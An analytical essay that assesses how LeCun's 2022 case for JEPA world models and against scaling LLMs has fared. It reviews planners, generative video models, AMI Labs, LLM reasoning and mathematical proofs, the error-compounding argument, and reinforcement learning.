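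More levels did not always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%. A third level did badly in the block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were so short that only 58% of the training data remained usable. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared planned paths with those of human operators, without moving an arm. They name a test on a physical robot as a next step.

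The search also takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), the standard H-JEPA planner starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. Even the fourth level moves only 40 simulator steps at a time. *WARP-JEPA* replaces the refinement with a network that produces plans in one pass. This is similar to LeCun's idea that repeated planning should turn into habit.

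In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology tried longer tasks with LeWorldModel's training method. A simulated robot rearranged blocks in tasks of up to 14 skills, such as moving or stacking a block. The world model predicted the result of a whole skill at once. With hand-written labels for the skills and rules for when each one applies, the planner solved over 90% of tasks that needed up to six skills. The best learned alternative matched the labels on single skills, but its success rate fell to between half and three-quarters of that level on tasks of two to five skills.

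Much of the labels' advantage came from the rules, which specified the actions available to the planner. Beyond six skills, even the labelled version got worse because of the search, not the world model's predictions. LeCun had left both problems open in 2022. The Delft robot also started with more help than he intended, because it received the blocks' positions directly and learned from demonstrations already divided into skills.

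Driving models show the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that DINO-WM and a similar model planned well but needed over a minute per scene, while LeWorldModel was fast but planned badly. Their own model compares 256 possible paths in 0.8 seconds. Given a photograph of where the human driver ended up, about 20 metres ahead, it chose paths that ended 4.0 metres from that spot on average, or 2.8 metres when choosing among 8,192 paths. This is a useful test of a world model, but a 2.8-metre error may put a car in the wrong lane, and a car on the road would not have a photograph of where it will end up.

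### The generative rivals

LeCun argued in 2022 that models which predict tokens suit text, which has a finite vocabulary, but not video. Engineers have since found ways around this limit. Some compress video into tokens and predict those. Others use diffusion, in which a network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible video remains. A diffusion model can generate a sharp video of one possible future without listing a probability for every alternative, so it doesn't have to blur them together.

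Generative models have performed far better than one would expect from LeCun's argument. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) generates worlds that a user can walk around in for several minutes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that combines diffusion with autoregressive prediction and handles text, images, video and 3D. It can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path the user chooses, and World Labs says its performance keeps improving with more computation.

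A world model's output can look real and still be wrong, though. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 works and found that generative world models can replace conventional simulators for some interactive uses. But objects still appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift over long sequences, and the same action can have different effects at different times. Only 6 of the 163 systems they examined let a program look up the state of an object, such as its position or mass. A planner that relies on such a model may exploit the model's errors.

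The Dreamer models combine the two approaches LeCun presents as alternatives. They learn partly by reconstructing images, but predict and practise in a compact representation. Wang and colleagues report that DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. Its world model includes random latent variables, which LeCun called for and the main JEPA models still lack.

Robot policies built on vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, learn from demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction directly into movements, without planning with a world model. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its policy π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. These tasks are much longer than moving a cup, and the instruction can be a sentence instead of a photograph. V-JEPA 2-AC beat Octo, but Octo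 is an older and weaker policy trained by imitation, so the result is little evidence of how V-JEPA 2-AC compares with current ones. Video generators are moving in this direction too. Cosmos Policy produces actions directly, which removes the need for a 4-minute search.

### Has the claim about video held?

LeCun was wrong about what generative models can produce, but he has a better case that JEPA training gives robots more useful representations than generative training does.

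*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) is the fairest large comparison of four frozen encoders of the same size: V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, and VideoPrism, which learned partly by matching videos with text. V-JEPA 2.1 remained the most accurate as the researchers added noise, blur and other damage to the videos. When they removed many patches, it named 46.1% of actions correctly, against 2.7% for VideoPrism. When they played videos backwards, the V-JEPA models were the most likely to switch their answer to the opposite action, for example from pushing to pulling.

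They then paired each encoder with the same predictor and planner in a simulated manipulation task. The planner almost always succeeded with the V-JEPA encoders and failed in most episodes with the other two.

However, the encoders also differed in their training data and amount of computation, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because the original V-JEPA came close to V-JEPA 2 with about a tenth as much data. But VideoMAEv2 dates from 2023 and is far less capable than current video generators, whose internal representations might do much better.

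*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) uses a more tightly controlled setting, a toy world where a point moves around a plane. The results of predicting representations and predicting observations differed more as noise and the number of planning steps grew. At 25 steps, planning with representations succeeded clearly more often. LeCun predicted this effect, and the toy world is simple enough to isolate it. None of these studies compares a modern generator with a JEPA trained on equal data and computation on natural video, which would be much more conclusive.

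### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he told the RAISE conference the following July that he had left to build world models. His new company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and run by Alex LeBrun. On 10 March 2026 it announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Bezos Expeditions.

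AMI has a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla. In VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun says customers might want such models because one can give them goals and "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". In V-JEPA 2-AC, at least, the planner only reduces the distance between two representations, and whether that accomplishes the goal depends on what information the encoder has kept.

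AMI has shown research but no product. Its staff co-wrote the H-JEPA and driving papers, which appeared in autumn 2026. Michael Rabbat, who helped lead work on V-JEPA 2 at Meta, is now AMI's vice president of world models. In September he said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that AMI is keeping quiet on purpose, because naming a market early would invite competitors into it.

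## The arguments against large language models and how they have fared

LeCun devotes only about two pages of the 2022 paper to language models. He grants that they have been "astonishingly successful" at capturing the knowledge in text, but argues that they reason poorly, cannot take on a goal and have shallow common sense. He also argues that making them larger will not bring them to human level. He expects reward to play a minor part in a machine that reaches that level.

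Some of LeCun's criticisms describe "current models", which in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, meant systems like OpenAI's GPT-3. Those criticisms could be accurate about GPT-3 without applying to its successors. He derives the rest from the design of LLMs, so they should hold for any later model of the same kind.

### Reasoning and search

LeCun wrote that current models were "only capable of very limited forms of reasoning", which was a fair assessment. In the same month, testers told GPT-3 that six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined. GPT-3 answered five instead of seven, according to *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), although it had answered correctly in 2020.

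His argument from the design of LLMs is stronger. An LLM has no abstract latent variables, like the z that stood for left or right at the fork in the road. LeCun thinks it therefore can't explore several interpretations of a situation or search for the best way to reach a goal. If he is right, even a much larger LLM should fail at problems that require trying many approaches and dropping most of them.

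Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of this. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

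Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but objects that Claude did not do it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have managed without such guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's own account that Claude far outpaced him near the end. It's hard for outsiders to divide the credit, but a model with very limited reasoning would have been little help at any stage of this proof. The 2022 description therefore no longer applies, and the argument from design gave the wrong prediction.

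The argument seems flawed because a model can search in its own text. A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer at once can't do more computation for a hard question. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can do more computation and refer back to intermediate results. It can write "suppose the car goes left", work out what follows, find a contradiction and try "right", using words instead of the latent variable z to represent each possibility.

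LeCun answers, in his conversation with Manyika, that there is "no search in a pure LLM". Some systems generate many candidate answers and use another network to pick the best. He calls these "no longer pure LLMs" and their search very primitive, because he thinks search should take place in an abstract continuous space, not among tokens. This is consistent with his 2022 design, but it doesn't quite cover a model that proposes, criticises and revises within a single output, because the same network does all three one token at a time.

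### Setting a goal

The paper's boldest claim here is that "dynamically specifying a goal in such models is essentially impossible". Read plainly, this means a user can't give a running model a new goal and have it choose suitable steps. That was doubtful even in 2022, since people already gave GPT-3 new tasks by describing them in the prompt.

The claim that large language models cannot take on a goal is much harder to defend now. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model still fails on most projects, but it could hardly succeed on two in five without taking on a goal.

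LeCun probably had something more demanding in mind. In his proposed agent, a goal is a cost function, whereas a prompt to an LLM is only more text that makes some continuations more likely. Nothing in an LLM's design forces the output to serve the goal. Slides from his September 2025 seminar at New York University, quoted by PPC Land, describe LLMs as "not controllable" and impossible to make factual.

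This version has held up better, because models still ignore instructions and invent facts. However, a cost function guarantees less than it seems to. When someone doubled a weight, the agent with the hot plate crossed the plate even though it minimised its cost perfectly.

### Common sense from text

LeCun argues that much of common sense is not in any text, because people acquire it by interacting with the physical world. An LLM has no such experience, so he considers its common sense "very shallow" and possibly disconnected from reality. One test is to ask models about everyday situations that nobody has written down and see whether their mistakes persist as models improve.

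LeCun gave an example on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in January 2022. If someone pushes a table with a phone lying on it, the phone moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind.

LeCun may well have been right that nobody had written about phones on pushed tables. But people have written a great deal about cups on trays, cargo in lorries and passengers on trains, and a model that predicts this text well has to learn what these cases have in common. A correct answer to the phone question is now weak evidence that a model has learned this, because the answer has been on the internet since the interview.

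Broader tests at the time favoured LeCun. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* reports that the model succeeded on 71 of 157 questions (45%) in 2020 and 40 of 80 (50%) in June 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander took the other side in *My Bet*. He gave a recent version of GPT-3 questions that the older GPT-2 had got wrong, adding a similar question each time in case OpenAI had patched the originals, and concluded that size would fix such errors. The GPT-3 testers objected that he had retried only questions the model had got wrong in 2020. The objection is a good one, because such a test can't reveal answers that got worse, like the one about the frogs.

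Alexander was nevertheless closer to the truth about what came next, at least for questions in words. The evidence on perception is different. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to chance on Garrido and colleagues' videos of physically impossible events. It is now an old model, but its result shows that a system can describe what happens to a phone on a table and still be unable to recognize when a video of one shows something impossible.

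### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is a later addition. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits it to the 2022 paper, but LeCun does not use it in his case against scaling there. It comes from talks he began giving in 2023, and it was still in the New York slides in 2025. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

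P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of making an answer wrong, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. LeCun concludes in his slides that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, so the dispute is over the assumptions. Miranda lists three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The last one matters most. Suppose a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each step. In the long run it must leave the right track as often as it returns, so if π is the share of steps on track,

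πe = (1 − π)r, which gives π = r / (r + e)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, π is 0.05/0.051, or 98%, however long the output.

This is the chance of being on track at a given step, not the chance of never having made a mistake. LeCun's formula would still apply to a live interpreter, who can't take back what they have said, but a model working towards a final answer can make several mistakes along the way as long as it has corrected them by the end.

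An outside checker helps even more, provided it can check the work in pieces. If a model has to produce 10,000 correct tokens in one go at e = 0.001, it needs about 22,000 attempts on average, or some 220 million tokens. If a checker instead approves each block of 1,000 tokens before the model moves on, each block takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole job takes about 27,000 tokens. Lean can do this for a proof, since a mathematician can split the proof into lemmas and have each one checked separately, but almost no similar checker exists for a business plan.

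LeCun's argument also has a subtler form that doesn't need the formula. A model that has learned only from finished human writing has seen few examples of anyone recovering from the kind of mistakes it makes. Each mistake puts it in a less familiar situation, where it is more likely to make another. I find this much more plausible as an account of early LLMs, which often got stuck after making a mistake. But it also suggests a remedy, which is to train the model on its own attempts, including those with mistakes, and reward it when it recovers.

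In 2025 the evidence still looked fairly good for LeCun. Apple researchers found that reasoning models broke down on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so each extra disc roughly doubles the solution's length. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented this as a sign that written reasoning had not fixed the old failures.

Results on long tasks have since improved greatly. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, it reported up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of mostly software tasks, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months.

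Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with the version that allows repairs, by measuring how the success rate falls as outputs get longer. METR's headline figure gives only one point on each model's curve, so it can't settle that comparison, but it does count against "not fixable". In LeCun's formula, P falls to one half at a length of about 0.69/e, so a 27-fold increase in that length would mean e had fallen to about a twenty-seventh of its earlier value. And if an agent writes a million tokens on a task and succeeds half the time, the formula implies a fatal error only about once in 1.4 million tokens. Models make visible mistakes far more often than that, so most of those mistakes must not be fatal.

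### Scale, reward and what the labs added

LeCun's main claim is that "scaling is not enough", both because large language models supposedly cannot search and because of his argument about video. As a claim about scaling alone, it is nearly impossible to test, because AI companies did not rely on scaling alone.

Developers first used reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, with people rating the answers. Later they applied it to huge numbers of mathematics and programming exercises whose answers a computer can check, and long written reasoning became much more effective. They also gave models tools, such as a web browser and the ability to run code, and trained them on images as well as text.

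Reinforcement learning has proved more important than LeCun expected. He had two good reasons for thinking reward would play "a relatively minor role". Trials in the real world are slow and risky, and a reward carries little information: if a model writes a 10,000-token proof and learns only whether it passed, it receives at most one bit. But a failed proof uses up only computation, so a company can let a model fail millions of times. LeCun was right that prediction has to come first, since an untrained network would practically never stumble on a valid proof to be rewarded for, but he underestimated how much reward could add afterwards.

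Whether the result is still what LeCun bet against depends on how one reads him. The paper's target is LLMs and, more generally, large transformers "trained with a form of generative self-supervised learning". It explicitly includes models that turn other kinds of input into tokens, so a model that also takes images is still a target. Today's models still generate one token after another. As far as outsiders can tell, the labs got these results without replacing them with a JEPA or a planner that minimises an energy. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the architecture behind the mathematical results it released that October.

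LeCun said that scaling would not be enough, and the labs did add other methods. A system that proposes a step, runs a test and tries again is closer to his Mode-2 planning than GPT-3 was. He can reasonably argue that the field moved towards search because plain next-token prediction fell short.

I think this defence works for the slogan but not for the argument behind it. LeCun argued that the design of LLMs ruled out search and goals, not just that they would need extra training, and the same basic design now supports both. His paper also rejects scale, reward and built-in symbol manipulation as separate routes, without considering them in combination. The Riemann proof drew on all three, using a large model, reinforcement learning and a symbolic proof checker.

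### LeCun's present case

LeCun now grants that LLMs do well at mathematics and code. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, six days after OpenAI's release, he said this is because such tasks involve predictable sequences, whereas most real-world information is far less predictable. He added that no robot can do a new task without training and no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in hours. The remarks appear in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Korea Herald.

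The 2022 argument about reasoning contains no exception for mathematics, so this is a retreat, though a sensible one. "Predictable" also seems the wrong word for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. A computer can check results in both mathematics and code, as LeCun pointed out to Manyika. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything one can definitely test. Marcus suspected in October that OpenAI's system might not generalize outside such domains.

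The two explanations matter for the bet because they predict different results. If the obstacle is the physical world, LLMs should do well at all symbolic work and badly at robotics. If the obstacle is the lack of a way to check answers, they should struggle with symbolic work that is hard to grade, such as choosing a research question, and do better in robotics wherever a simulator can score their attempts.

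In his other main argument, LeCun compares the text used to train a large language model with the visual data a young child receives. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), published ten days after the Riemann proof, reports his figures. Training a large model takes 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, a total of 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

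The arithmetic is correct, but it compares unlike things. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as what reached it a moment earlier, and a JEPA is designed to discard most of it. Children born blind acquire common sense too. The conclusion also applies only to models trained on text alone, and the leading models now train on other kinds of data as well.

Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports a newer argument. In a study posted on 29 October, LeCun and Balestriero say that a small model trained on good data forms a better representation of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it would show that the small model is more efficient, but not which of the two can do more with its representation.

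LeCun had made much of this case to Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, in a debate that The Decoder reported around the time LeCun left Meta. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule, applied at enormous scale, produced complex organisms. He cited models that solved Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and studies of models' internal circuits that found calculation methods nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off. LeCun replied with his argument about video and pointed out that there were still no robots to clear the dinner table or fill the dishwasher.

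Brown's side has gained far more since then. Within about a year, the best example of machine mathematics went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun's examples have changed less. Robots have cleaned kitchens they had never seen, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but neither comes close to a teenager's ability to learn a new physical skill in a few hours. The lack of robots that can do this shows that the problem is unsolved, but not that JEPA will solve it.

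LeCun has also made forecasts with deadlines. At Davos in January 2025, he said that the current LLM paradigm would last three to five years, and that within five years, by January 2030, nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. That spring, he told the Big Technology Podcast that there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs. He also dismissed as "complete BS" the idea of having a "country of genius in a data center" within two years, or by spring 2027. *AMI not AGI?* links the interview to his advice to researchers in Paris in February 2025 not to work on LLMs.
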